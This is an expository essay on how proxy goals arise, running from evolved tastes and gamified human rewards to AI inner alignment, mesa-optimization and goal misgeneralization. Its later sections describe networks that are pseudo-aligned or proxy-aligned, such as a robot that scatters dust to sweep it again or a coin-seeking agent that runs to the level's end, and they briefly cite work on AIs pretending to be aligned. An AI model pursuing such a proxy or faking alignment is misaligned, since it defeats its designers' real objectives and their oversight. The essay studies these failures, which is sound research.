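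*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes an earlier experiment on the same grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Drinking did not add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 rewards tested, every one that beat the best eating-only reward punished thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. The best results came when a hungry agent's reward was 0.04 lower per step if it was also thirsty. Agents with much stronger penalties drank more but ate less.

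In the 2010 paper, the researchers attribute the advantage in the boxes experiment to the agents' short lives. With enough time in an unchanging world, a Q-learner rewarded only for eating would learn the behaviour that maximizes eating. More time would not have helped the forgetful worm-hunting bird in the same paper, because its model of the world was wrong.

### Why food rather than offspring

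The simulated agents could at least observe their fitness directly, because it consisted of meals. Real fitness depends on offspring, which are few and arrive late. The economist Arthur Robson built a theory of evolved goals on this fact. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) considers an individual who chooses repeatedly between two gambles with unknown odds (a two-armed bandit). Each play yields some food, and each amount of food leads to a certain expected number of offspring. The gambles are new, so selection cannot have built in the right choice between them. But food has affected reproduction in the same way for many generations, so selection can build in a *utility function*, which assigns a value to each amount of food.

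With this function and a rule of thumb, the individual learns which gamble is better without holding any beliefs about probabilities. Robson also proved a converse, that any rule that works for all possible gambles must behave as if it contained this utility function.

An individual could instead count its own offspring after each gamble. In *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, Robson (2001) argues that the sample would be too small. Robson and Robalino (2025) give an example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B reverses these probabilities. An individual tries each option once, commits to the one that produced more, and tosses a coin if they tie. It commits to the worse option one time in three.

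More trials reduce the error slowly. With three trials of each option, the individual still chooses wrongly about 21% of the time, and with ten of each, about 6.5%. But ten trials of each would produce thirty offspring on average, and a couple in a stable population has only two. An innate preference for A avoids the mistake. Individuals with this preference average 5/3 offspring from the option they commit to, compared with 14/9 for those who try each option once. The difference is about 7% per generation, enough for a line of experimenters to fall to about half the size of the other line in ten generations.

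Animals can learn well when the feedback is food. Robson cites a 1978 experiment in which Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor let great tits choose between two food sources with unknown success rates. The birds gave up some food early to find out which source was better, and came within 5% of the theoretical maximum. They could do this because a bird gets far more meals than it has chicks.

The goal in Robson's model differs only slightly from fitness. The utility of a meal is the average number of offspring that such meals led to in the past, so it predicts fitness accurately as long as conditions stay the same. Robson compares it with the scores that the chess computer Deep Blue gave to positions it could not search beyond. In terms of reward shaping, this utility is closer to a hint than to a different goal. But unlike a chess program, which eventually receives the result of the game, an animal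 may never get enough evidence to correct its tastes.

Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios ignore relevant distinctions made in other evolutionary theories, and that accounting for them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. Selection could also have produced specialized rules of thumb instead of one function that values everything. The small-sample argument would still apply to such rules, because it only explains why they should respond to food or sex rather than to the number of offspring.

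### Tastes that correct bad judgement

In Robson's model, a taste supplies information that the individual has no time to collect. In Samuelson and Swinkels's *Information, evolution and utility* (2006), tastes correct systematic errors. An animal can accept or reject an option, such as a meal that is dangerous to reach. It survives to reproduce with probability $p$ if it accepts and $q$ if it rejects. It gets a noisy signal about each probability and must use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates, so it cannot adjust if one kind of signal is less reliable than the other.

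Let $\Delta = p - q$ be the true advantage of accepting and $\delta$ the animal's estimate of it. The animal values success at 1 and the act of accepting at $y$, so it accepts when $y + \delta > 0$. If $y$ is zero, it cares only about success. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the $y$ which maximizes fitness satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\Delta \mid \delta = -y\,] = 0.$$

The animal should therefore be undecided exactly when accepting and rejecting are equally good on average. If the options are equally good whenever they look equal to the animal, the best $y$ is zero and fitness is the best goal. Otherwise, the animal does better if it also likes or dislikes the act itself.

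In one of the paper's examples, $p$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the animal observes it exactly. The value of $q$ is always 1/3, but the animal's signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1 that carries no information. When the animal estimates the advantage of accepting at $t$, the true advantage is $\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{2}t$ on average. This average is zero at $t = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the best taste is $y = \tfrac{1}{3}$.

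An animal that cares only about success survives 50% of the time, and adding the taste raises this to about 52.5%. An animal that knew $q$ was always 1/3 would survive about 55.6% of the time without the taste. So the taste recovers a little less than half of what the animal loses by not knowing $q$.

Animals would do better if they were born with the relevant knowledge, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this is much harder to evolve. A small mutation can make an animal like carrots a bit more, and the taste will spread if those animals have more descendants. Innate knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would require many coordinated changes to the brain. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule for all signals is unrealistic, but they think any brain has to process information too coarsely to distinguish all the situations it meets.

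The model also explains why some urges are nearly irresistible. Suppose that when the animal estimates the advantage at $t$, the true advantage averages $a + bt$. The best taste is then $y = a/b$. If $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$, it equals 0.4, and a confident judgement can still override it. If the animal's estimates are so uninformative that $b = 0.1$, the best taste is 2. No estimate can be lower than −1, so the animal accepts every time. Samuelson and Swinkels give blinking as an example. People can hold their eyes open for a few seconds, but they are unlikely ever to have good evidence for doing so longer.

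Goals can depend on options that a person turns down. Early humans could judge the dangers of a hunting trip fairly well, but they could learn little from a run of good years about the chance of famine in the next one. Suppose that the best bonus is 0.1 for hunting a meal and 0.4 for eating one that is already there. A single taste for meat cannot provide both bonuses, but a taste of 0.1 combined with a discomfort of 0.3 at leaving visible food uneaten can. A person with these feelings would be happier if cashews were kept out of sight, and might stay away from a restaurant to avoid being tempted by its menu. Samuelson and Swinkels did not test this account against new data. It shows that such feelings could be useful, but not that they evolved for this reason.

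Liking an act is useful only to the extent that the animal misjudges its consequences. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it does not need to enjoy courtship as well. Samuelson and Swinkels state that an agent that fully understood the world would do strictly better with its number of descendants as its only goal. The disadvantage of pursuing fitness directly therefore disappears here too once the agent has the missing resource, which is knowledge of how the world works rather than planning depth or memory.

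### Happiness on a limited scale

The feeling that rewards an animal may have limited precision. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a tool for ranking actions. As Collins explains in *The evolution of happiness*, they ask what selection would do if people's capacity to feel happiness were constrained. They conclude that happiness should measure success relative to a reference point that moves as the individual learns what is achievable.

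For example, a hypothetical forager feels happiness on a scale from 0 to 10 and cannot notice a difference smaller than 1. If the scale has to cover daily yields from 0 to 5,000 calories, each point stands for 500 calories. Two hunting grounds that yield 2,000 and 2,300 calories then differ by 0.6 points, so the forager cannot tell which is better. If the scale covers only 1,500 to 2,500 calories, the same two places differ by 3 points.

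The narrower scale has to move when conditions change. In a rich valley where every option yields more than 4,000 calories, everything would feel like a 10 and the forager would again be unable to choose. The forager's own recent results and those of its neighbours are evidence of what the valley offers. Rayo and Becker derive both habituation and comparison with peers from updating the scale on this evidence, which also makes happiness return to its long-term average after good or bad events.

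Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022) reach a similar conclusion by starting from individuals' limited capacity to make fine distinctions. They describe a simple mechanism that adjusts utility to the distribution of rewards an individual encounters, and eventually minimizes the probability of a wrong choice. Their model produces the "hedonic treadmill", the tendency of people to get used to improvements, and a preference for consumption that rises over time.

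An adjustable scale differs from fitness more subtly than a taste for opening boxes does. On any one day, the forager still prefers more food to less, and the adjustment only helps it see the difference. The conflict with fitness appears over longer periods. A forager that moves to the rich valley eats twice as much but soon feels no happier than before. If it then chose where to live by recalling how happy it had been in each place, it could go back to the poor one.

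### When the world changes

All these goals depend on regularities in past environments. Many birds prefer to incubate the largest egg they can see. This is probably a good rule in the wild, but experimenters have got birds to sit on objects far too large to be eggs.

In Robson and Robalino's example, an innate preference for option A becomes a disadvantage if conditions change and option B becomes the better one. Individuals with that preference then expect 4/3 offspring, while those who try both options still expect 14/9. The innate preference gives more expected offspring only if the chance that A is still better exceeds two-thirds. When evidence is this scarce, a built-in goal can be worth having even if it is wrong nearly a third of the time.

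Contraception is the usual example in humans. For most of history, people who wanted sex tended to have children whether or not they wanted them. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, and they use it knowing exactly what it does. This complicates the idea that an agent no longer needs a proxy once it understands enough. By Samuelson and Swinkels's argument, people who understand reproduction this well have less need of an innate desire for sex to make them reproduce. But their understanding grew over a few generations, too fast for selection to replace the desire, so they still have it and use what they know to satisfy it.

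Evolved goals are also evidence of weak mitigation only, because earlier generations paid for the search: animals with bad tastes left fewer descendants.

A blog post, *human intelligence may be alignment-limited*, conjectures that this kind of divergence limits how intelligent humans can be. It assumes that greater intelligence requires a longer childhood with more mental self-improvement, and that people's values drift further from the evolved goals as a result. Beyond some point, the loss from drift would outweigh the gain from greater capability. The post hypothesizes that falling fertility and obsessive hobbies in safe, well-fed societies might be symptoms. If the conjecture were true, it would be some evidence that AI systems face a similar trade-off between capability and alignment.

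The post gives little support for the conjecture. It considers only one other explanation, that high intelligence needs a genome with unusually few harmful mutations, and rejects it because very intelligent people have such different kinds of minds. Samuelson and Swinkels mention that human brains use an unusual amount of energy and that babies' large heads put mothers at risk in childbirth. Either could limit intelligence without any drift in values. The conjecture would also not show that aligned minds have to be less intelligent, because the limit it describes applies to a mind whose goals drift away from fitness as it develops. A mind that reliably kept fitness as its goal would not face this limit.

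### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some AI safety researchers use human evolution as a warning. Selection favoured fitness for millions of years but produced people who do not aim for it, so training an AI system to achieve an objective may also produce a system that pursues a different one. Whether trained networks do acquire other goals is a separate, empirical question.

One objection is that selection acts on an animal's whole *policy*, meaning how it behaves and learns. Genes spread according to how many descendants their carriers leave, and selection does not act separately on whether an animal has accurate beliefs or the right goal. Developers of some AI systems can work on these parts one at a time. They can train a model of the world to make accurate predictions, specify a reward, and have the system search for a plan that the model predicts will earn a high reward. They can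 also test the plan in simulated situations that have never occurred, as far as their computing power allows.

Critics of this objection point out that genes do not specify human decisions either. Genes specify a brain with some built-in rewards and ways of learning, and the brain acquires its behaviour during life. Proponents of the objection answer that they count the learning process as part of the policy. They also concede that the separation solves only part of the problem, because what people want is complicated, and a system taught from examples with systematic errors may learn the wrong reward. The separation is also less useful for a system trained as one large network, where developers may not be able to find a distinct goal to inspect or replace.

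Fitness is also an odd objective because biologists usually measure it relative to other members of the species. If carriers of one gene leave 1.2 offspring each and carriers of an alternative version leave 1.5, the first gene's share of the population shrinks even though the number of its carriers grows. What counts as fit changes whenever a new variant appears or the environment changes, and selection sometimes even lowers average fitness. The designer of an AI system, by contrast, can choose a fixed objective.

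These differences make evolution a less reliable guide to what AI systems will want. Robson's explanation of why animals value food over offspring still applies, because it depends on how often an agent can observe the outcome that matters. A company that wants a program to maximize its profits over ten years will see that result only once a decade, no matter how precisely it can write the goal into the program.

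## People who reach a goal sooner when scored on something else

Someone writing a thesis, like a company with a ten-year profit target, gets little feedback on the goal that matters. Many people therefore set themselves another goal, such as writing 300 words a day. Psychologists have tested whether people make better decisions when they get points for each step towards a distant goal. The people in these experiments had natural limits, unlike the simulated birds, whose limits Sorg and his colleagues chose.

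*Resource rationality* is a way of describing those limits. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, model human thinking as the best use of limited computation. If $u(h)$ is the value of the decision that a way of thinking $h$ leads to, and $c(h)$ is the cost of the time and effort it takes, the best way of thinking is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(h) - c(h)\,]$$

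where $\mathcal{H}$ contains only what a human brain can do. This is close to bounded optimality with the brain as the machine. A shopper who stops after three reviews may be thinking well, even if forty would have led her to a slightly better kettle. Lieder and Griffiths argue that models of this kind can reconcile people's impressive mental abilities with their apparent irrationality.

### Points that plan ahead for the player

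If planning takes people too much effort, someone else could do the planning and build the result into the rewards. Lieder and Griffiths tried this with an online game in *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification*. The player flies an airplane between six cities. Each city offers two flights, and the map shows how many points each flight gains or loses. After every flight, the round has a one-in-six chance of ending.

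Only one loop gains points overall. It gains 140 points on the flight from Smithsville to Jonesville, then loses 30, 70 and 30 on the way back through Williamsville and Bakersville, which leaves 10 points per lap. Most people avoid the flight that loses 70, because the other flight out of Williamsville loses only 30. A player has to plan four flights ahead to see that the bigger loss is worth taking.

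Lieder and Griffiths changed the numbers on the map so that looking one flight ahead was enough. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total that a perfect player can expect from city $s$ onwards. A flight from $s$ to $s'$ that really earns $r$ then shows

$$r' = r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

plus a constant that is the same for every flight. Here $\gamma$ is 5/6, the chance that the round continues. This is reward shaping with the true long-run values as potentials. Both flights out of a city have the same $V^*(s)$, so the flight with the higher number is always the better one in the long run. At Williamsville, the calculation gives the following numbers.

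| | Flight to Brownsville | Flight to Bakersville |
|---|---|---|
| Real points | −30 | −70 |
| Expected points afterwards | −13 | +41 |
| Long-run total | −43 | −29 |
| Points on the changed map | −12 | +2 |

A second group saw points based on a rough estimate of each city's value, calculated from its distance to Smithsville, where the 140-point flight starts. A third group saw a 50-point bonus for each flight that brought them closer to Smithsville, with no penalty for flying away from it. A control group saw the real points. Lieder and Griffiths judged all 186 players in their analysis by the real points.

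| Points on the map | Median real points per round | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Real points | −18.75 | 1.72 seconds |
| Based on exact long-run values | +5.00 | 1.14 seconds |
| Based on estimated values | −5.00 | 1.65 seconds |
| Bonus for approaching Smithsville | −21.25 | 1.12 seconds |

The players with exact points were faster and performed better than the control group. The bonus for approaching Smithsville made players just as fast, but they performed no better than the control group. As with the simulated bicycle's first bonus, a player can collect it repeatedly by going in circles. A loop through Jonesville, Clarksville and Smithsville earns nothing without the bonus, since it loses 70 points twice and gains 140 once. Two of its three flights lead closer to Smithsville, so the bonus raises its average to 33 points per flight. The loop that is profitable without the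 bonus averages only 27.5 with it.

Many players followed the worthless loop, and practice made this worse. In Jonesville, where the two loops separate, players with this bonus chose correctly less often in the last five rounds than in the first five. Players whose points came from exact or estimated values improved some of their choices with practice.

The players did not know that anyone had changed the points. They pursued one score while the researchers judged them by another, which makes this experiment the closest human counterpart to the foraging simulations. But the exact points did not change which flights were best, so they served only as a hint. Someone also had to solve the game before the players could benefit. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that computing exact points requires perfect knowledge of the situation and the person's preferences, which is easy to get for a map of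 six cities but may be unavailable in practice.

### Points for people who know the real goal

In a second version of the game, players earned in-game dollars and saw the computed points as stars, which had no monetary value but led to promotions for the player's pilot. The analysis covered 316 people in four groups. The median player lost $0.73 per round without stars, but gained $0.17 when the number of stars combined a flight's immediate payment with its later consequences. That gain was statistically indistinguishable from the $0.42 that players gained when the dollar amounts themselves included the computed points.

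When the stars showed only the later consequences, players had to add stars and dollars to compare flights. They lost $0.50 per round, which was not reliably better than players who saw no stars. The effort of even one addition per flight seems to have removed most of the benefit.

These players knew their goal was to earn dollars, and the instructions told them that the flight with more stars was better. The stars may therefore have worked as advice, and a player who followed it would do better without wanting stars.

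Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues then tested the method on procrastination. Participants got a to-do list of five daunting writing assignments and could earn $20 by finishing all of them before a distant deadline. One group saw a plain list, and another earned the same number of points for every assignment. Of the other two groups, one earned points and the other earned virtual dollars, in amounts that depended on how much closer each assignment brought the person to the $20.

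| List | Finished all five assignments |
|---|---|
| No points | 58.6% |
| Equal points for every assignment | 53.6% |
| Computed points | 78.6% |
| Computed points, shown as virtual dollars | 92.3% |

The two groups with computed points had a combined completion rate of 85.2%, compared with 56.1% for the other two. The difference between points and virtual dollars could be due to chance, because each group had fewer than 30 people. Nearly all the benefit came from getting people to start. Computed points raised the share of people who finished the first assignment from about 60% to 87%, and about 95% of those who finished it went on to finish the rest, with or without points. Lieder told Scientific American in 2019 that the points give people close, attainable goals that show they are making progress.

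This result has less to do with computation than the flight game does. Everyone could work out that five finished assignments would earn $20, so the points helped more with motivation than with foresight. They helped counter people's tendency to give too much weight to immediate effort.

The fourth experiment added five assignments that were just as hard but earned only $1 in total. One group got points in proportion to the length of each assignment, a natural rule for someone who hasn't worked out what the assignments are worth. In this group, 41.9% of people worked on the $1 project, compared with 32.6% of people without points and 11.1% of people with computed points. The computed points clearly reduced wasted effort, but they may not have helped people reach the real goal. With them, 42.2% of people finished the $20 project, compared with 34.9% without points, a difference that could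 easily be due to chance.

Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Gamification of Behavior Change*, used the method outside the laboratory in a chatbot for people who wanted to drink water at a fixed moment each day. The chatbot estimated the strength of each person's habit as a number $s$ between 0 and 1. Drinking moved $s$ a tenth of the way towards 1, and failing to drink reduced it by a tenth. Drinking earned about $13(1-s)$ points, so people earned most while the habit was weak and drinking took the most effort. Someone who had drunk water at the chosen moment on two of the previous seven days started with $s = 2/7$ and would earn 9 points for drinking on the first day or lose 4 for failing to.

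Over 21 days, people with points reported drinking on 14.7 days on average, compared with 11.6 days both for people who got reminders and praise without points and for people who got none of these. Once the points stopped, the groups no longer differed. Self-reported habit strength rose in every group, but by no more in the group with points. The chatbot was meant to build a lasting habit, and there is no sign that the points helped with that. Less carefully chosen points can also do harm outside the laboratory, as a study cited by Lieder and colleagues found for Habitica, a popular habit-building app.

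### Subgoals that save planning

People also set themselves intermediate goals when nobody gives them points. Someone who walks from work to a post office they rarely visit might head first for a café they know. The café may not be on the shortest route, but it makes the route easier to plan. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, built a model of this choice. In the model, the value of heading from place $s$ to subgoal $z$ is

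$$Q(s,z) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell + t\,]$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the route that the person's planning method finds, and $t$ is the time the method takes to find it. The formula uses an average because some methods search partly at random. For each trip, the person chooses the sequence of subgoals with the highest total value. The best set of subgoals for a whole neighbourhood has the highest total averaged over all the trips the person might make there.

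Imagine a walker on a large open grid who needs to reach a goal. One planning method, breadth-first search, checks every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. For a goal 10 steps away, it checks at most 221 squares. If the walker first plans a route to a point halfway along the shortest path and then plans the rest, each search checks at most 61 squares. Suppose checking a square takes as much effort as taking a step.

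| Plan | Steps walked | Squares checked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trip at once | 10 | 221 | 231 |
| By way of the halfway point | 10 | 122 | 132 |
| By way of a café that makes the trip 12 steps long | 12 | 170 | 182 |

Even planning to stop at the café first is better than planning the whole trip at once, although it lengthens the walk. A subgoal does not help a walker who moves at random, because this walker might have reached the destination without passing through it. As with the simulated birds, an agent that cannot plan at all gains nothing from an easier goal. The walker in this model still wants to reach the post office and chooses subgoals only to get there.

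Correa and colleagues tested the model on 806 people. Each person learned one of 30 maps with eight locations by making 60 short trips. The screen usually showed only the connections from the current location, so people had to remember the rest. For each of ten trips, the researchers then asked people which location they would visit on the way, and later which one they would set as a subgoal. Finally, they asked people which location they would choose for instant teleportation.

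They compared several explanations of the answers. Three were versions of their own model with different planning methods. One of these, iterative deepening, searches one step ahead, then restarts and searches two steps ahead, and so on, much as chess players did in the psychologist de Groot's description. In two rival theories, people look for structure in the map, either by finding the most compact description of the best routes or by grouping densely connected locations. The last explanation is a simple rule called betweenness centrality, which favours locations that lie on many of the shortest routes. The numbers below measure how much better each explanation fits than random guessing.

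| Explanation | Subgoal question | Place-on-the-way question | Teleportation question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning costs, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning costs, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Compact description of routes | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Densely connected groups | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| Planning costs, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |

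The model with iterative deepening fits better than either rival theory on all three questions, but betweenness centrality fits better still. Its predictions are similar to the model's and take far less computation, so Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use it as an approximation. But calculating it still requires the shortest route between every pair of locations, and Correa and colleagues doubt that their participants worked these out. Finding the best subgoal exactly would take more computation than it saves on a single trip. Using subgoals can save computation overall only if the person reuses them for many trips, as the model assumes, or finds good ones by some simpler method that nobody has yet identified.

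The evidence also comes mainly from what people said they would do. Correa and colleagues checked these answers against earlier trips for which several routes were equally short. The route people had taken agreed with the subgoal they later named in 75.3% of cases, compared with 70.5% if they had chosen among those routes at random. People who more often said they would use no subgoal also took longer routes. This fits the idea that subgoals help, although these people may have known the map less well. The researchers had also told everyone on screen that setting subgoals might be helpful.

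*Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (2020), which presents an earlier version of the model, describes resource-rational analysis as a way to derive models from the assumption that people use their limited mental resources rationally. In *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, Rahnev (2020) objects that researchers sometimes turn this working assumption into a claim about what people are really like. The subgoal experiment gives some reason for the same caution, because the best-fitting explanation is a rule about the map that does not include planning costs.

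## Whether the cheapest goal to learn is the aligned one

Sorg chose the rewards for his simulated birds, and people walking to a post office choose their own subgoals. Developers of neural networks have less control. They choose a score, such as the number of mazes solved, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights until the score is high. If the trained network pursues a goal, nobody selected that goal directly, and the network learned that goal because the resulting behaviour scored well.

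*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the usual vocabulary for this situation. It defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. A training algorithm is an optimizer that searches for network weights that score highly on the *base objective*. If the resulting network is also an optimizer, it is called a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective is the *mesa-objective*.

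The mesa-objective is an internal goal. The base objective is the designer's objective, provided that the designer has written it down correctly. *Outer alignment* is the problem of writing it down correctly, and *inner alignment* is the problem of getting the network's own goal to match it. If the network plans perfectly for its goal, training solves

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\,], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\,].$$

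Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the behaviour they produce. The training algorithm ranks networks only by their behaviour, so two networks that behave identically in training get the same score even if their goals differ.

### When training produces a network that searches

A network can behave well without having a goal. Simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, so training does not favor a network that searches for good moves. Chess has too many positions for simple rules to be enough. When Hubinger and colleagues wrote, the best chess programs combined learned rules of thumb with a search that programmers had built in.

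Hubinger and colleagues describe the difference with a toy model. Training can supply $P$ bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of behaviours still under consideration. The environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which requires completely different behaviour. Training spends $f(x)$ bits on building a network that can supply $x$ bits of its own by searching, and divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

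$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. Suppose that $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$. The best division is as follows.

| Kinds of situation | Bits from training | Bits from the network's own search | Total | Total without any search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

With ten kinds of situation, search adds almost nothing. With a thousand, it multiplies the total by ten, because the network can direct all its search at the situation it is in. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable simplifications. Diversity is also central to *Physics of RL*, which analyses another toy model of training. The paper hypothesizes that more diverse training makes a network more likely to reason about how to earn reward, instead of acquiring behaviour that earns reward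 without such reasoning.

Limits on a network's running time and size also affect whether it learns to search. Searching takes time when the network runs, so a penalty on running time favours ready-made rules. But a limit on size can favour search, because a very short search procedure can produce complicated behaviour. For example, a general method for solving mazes may take up less space than a list of every turn in a long maze.

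### Good scores from a different goal

Suppose a network learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same behaviour in these mazes. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, a network with the second goal will go past the doors to reach those objects. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network *pseudo-aligned*, because its goal matches the base objective on the training data but not in every situation it may meet later. In training, it is outcome-aligned but not goal-aligned, because it reaches the doors only by pursuing red things.

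In *proxy alignment*, the network's goal correlates with the base objective during training. For example, a robot trained to clean floors might try to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible, which keeps the floor clean until the robot can scatter the dust and sweep it again. Another might try to collect dust in its vacuum. It cleans floors as long as they are the easiest source of dust, but it would switch to the soil in a potted plant if that were easier to collect.

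In *approximate alignment*, the network's goal is a rough copy of the base objective because the network cannot represent it exactly. For example, the designer of a cleaning robot might measure dust by weight, while the robot's small network can only distinguish clean floors from dirty ones. The robot would then leave each floor with as much dust as it can have and still count as clean.

In *suboptimality alignment*, a network with a goal other than the intended one does well because of a limitation or mistake in its planning. For example, a robot might want to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believe that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists. *(Non-deceptive) Suboptimality Alignment*, an essay by a self-described student of the subject, points out that the limitation can also be a lack of available actions.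 In its example, a traffic system tries to reduce queues at red lights, which speeds up traffic as long as the system controls only lights and lanes. When the city lets it control road signs as well, it sends drivers on long detours to avoid the queues. The author concedes that a real system would probably keep getting feedback on travel times and correct itself.

Sorg's birds with the designer's goal did better once they had the planning power or memory they had lacked. The robot whose goal is for less stuff to exist pursues that goal better when it has better information, but the outcome is worse by the designer's measure. A network can therefore perform well under tight limits even if its goal is not a good one to keep when the limits are relaxed.

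### Why limits might favour a proxy

Hubinger and colleagues treat a proxy as computation that training does in advance. A network that pursues the base objective directly has to work out how the things it can affect relate to that objective each time it runs. A network with a good proxy can skip this step and use the time to make better plans. In their extreme example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of having children twenty years later.

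This could depend on the computing budget. Suppose, for example, that a plan made with $c$ units of computation is worth $\log_2 c$ to the designer, so each doubling adds the same amount. The direct network uses 60 units to work out what the base objective requires. The proxy network uses none for this, but its plans are worth only 90% as much for the same planning computation because the proxy is imperfect.

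| Total computation | Value with the direct goal | Value with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| 150 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 12.0 |

Training that rewards performance would select the proxy with 100 units and the direct goal above about 150. The threshold depends on the assumed numbers, but a large enough budget removes the proxy's advantage whenever working out the objective takes a fixed amount of computation and the loss from the proxy's imperfection grows with the budget. If the computation needed to work out the objective instead grows with the complexity of the environment, as Hubinger and colleagues expect, a larger budget may not be enough to remove that advantage.

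They therefore call a penalty on running time a "double-edged sword". It makes training less likely to produce a network that searches, but it makes any network that does search more likely to pursue a proxy. If the penalty is strong enough, training can select the proxy even when the direct goal performs better.

A limit on size leads to a similar argument. Many goals usually fit any given set of training data, but only a few of them match the base objective everywhere. At least one of the others is probably simpler to describe. The difference in simplicity is largest when the network's inputs contain little information about the base objective, because the network then has to store the whole description itself. Early humans are an example, since they could not have learned about genes from anything they saw or heard.

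This argument is weaker for a network that has already learned a lot about people. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might only pretend to be aligned, Carlsmith (2023) argues that a sophisticated network will already represent concepts such as what humans would approve of. Its goal can then simply point to one of these concepts, so a simpler goal would save very little space. The argument from size is therefore strongest for small networks and for objectives that the network would not otherwise represent.

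The order in which a network learns could also matter. Most training algorithms make small changes and keep those that immediately improve the score. A network that pursues dust-free floors as a means to a pleasant home has to predict how its actions affect dust and how dust affects the home. Learning how dust affects the home doesn't improve the score until the network can predict how its actions affect dust. Hubinger and colleagues infer that networks may first become good at pursuing proxies, such as dust-free floors, and become aligned later, if at all.

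### Training data that cannot tell two goals apart

There is experimental evidence that networks learn proxies, but it concerns limited data more than limited computation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which an agent in a video game got a reward only for collecting a coin. The coin was usually at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the end anyway. The reward correctly expressed the designer's objective, but the training levels gave the agent little reason to learn "collect the coin" rather than "go to the end".

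*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) analyses a similar case, in which an agent should find the cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in one corner, so "go to the corner" is a good proxy. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of a thousand. An agent that always goes to the corner then gets 99.9% of the reward available in training, so replacing it would barely raise the average reward that the training algorithm maximizes. The paper proves that approximately maximizing average reward can produce an agent with the wrong goal if such mazes are rare enough.

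It instead proposes an objective that depends on the worst case. An agent's *regret* in a maze is the best possible reward minus the reward the agent gets. In the unusual maze, the agent that goes to the corner has the largest possible regret, however rare such mazes are. The paper proves that approximately minimizing the largest expected regret is robust to this kind of failure.

The arguments about computation matter more when data is limited. If two goals differ by only 0.1% of the reward, a penalty on size or running time needs to be only slightly larger than that to decide between them, whereas a small reduction in computation will not matter if they differ by half the reward.

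Designers could train the network in situations where the proxies fail. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this gets harder as the base objective gets more complicated. There are about a million descriptions shorter than 20 bits and about a billion shorter than 30 bits, and training would have to rule out every simpler goal that the network might find first. The task may be easier than this sounds, because one situation can rule out many goals at once. For example, a single maze with a blue door counts against every goal that depends on redness.

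One could test the argument about limits directly by training networks of different sizes, or with different amounts of computation, on the same mazes and measuring which goal each one learned. A brief search found no such experiment from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. The minimax-regret work concerns the training data and objective, and it does not show whether a smaller network would be more likely to go to the corner.

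### Parts that cannot carry the whole goal

Different goals may also arise inside a single agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act in, describes an agent that designs houses and, to save effort, gives one part of itself the job of designing the stairs. If that part cares only about stairs, it may produce an excellent staircase that leaves no room for a kitchen. If it cares about the whole house, it has to work through the whole design itself, and the agent saves nothing by delegating. An agent with ten parts that each worked through the whole design would need ten times the computation of designing the house once.

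The part therefore needs a goal that is smaller than the agent's but still depends on it, such as designing stairs that suit this house. Demski and Garrabrant think people may be able to arrange this for parts they design themselves. Arranging it is harder when an agent finds its parts by trial and error, as training does. A search that uses another search has to give it an easier problem, because repeating the same search would be pointless. They expect the inner search to have a goal that works like a good rule of thumb. If the outer search is for ways to make pizza, the inner one may pursue kneading dough and chopping ingredients.

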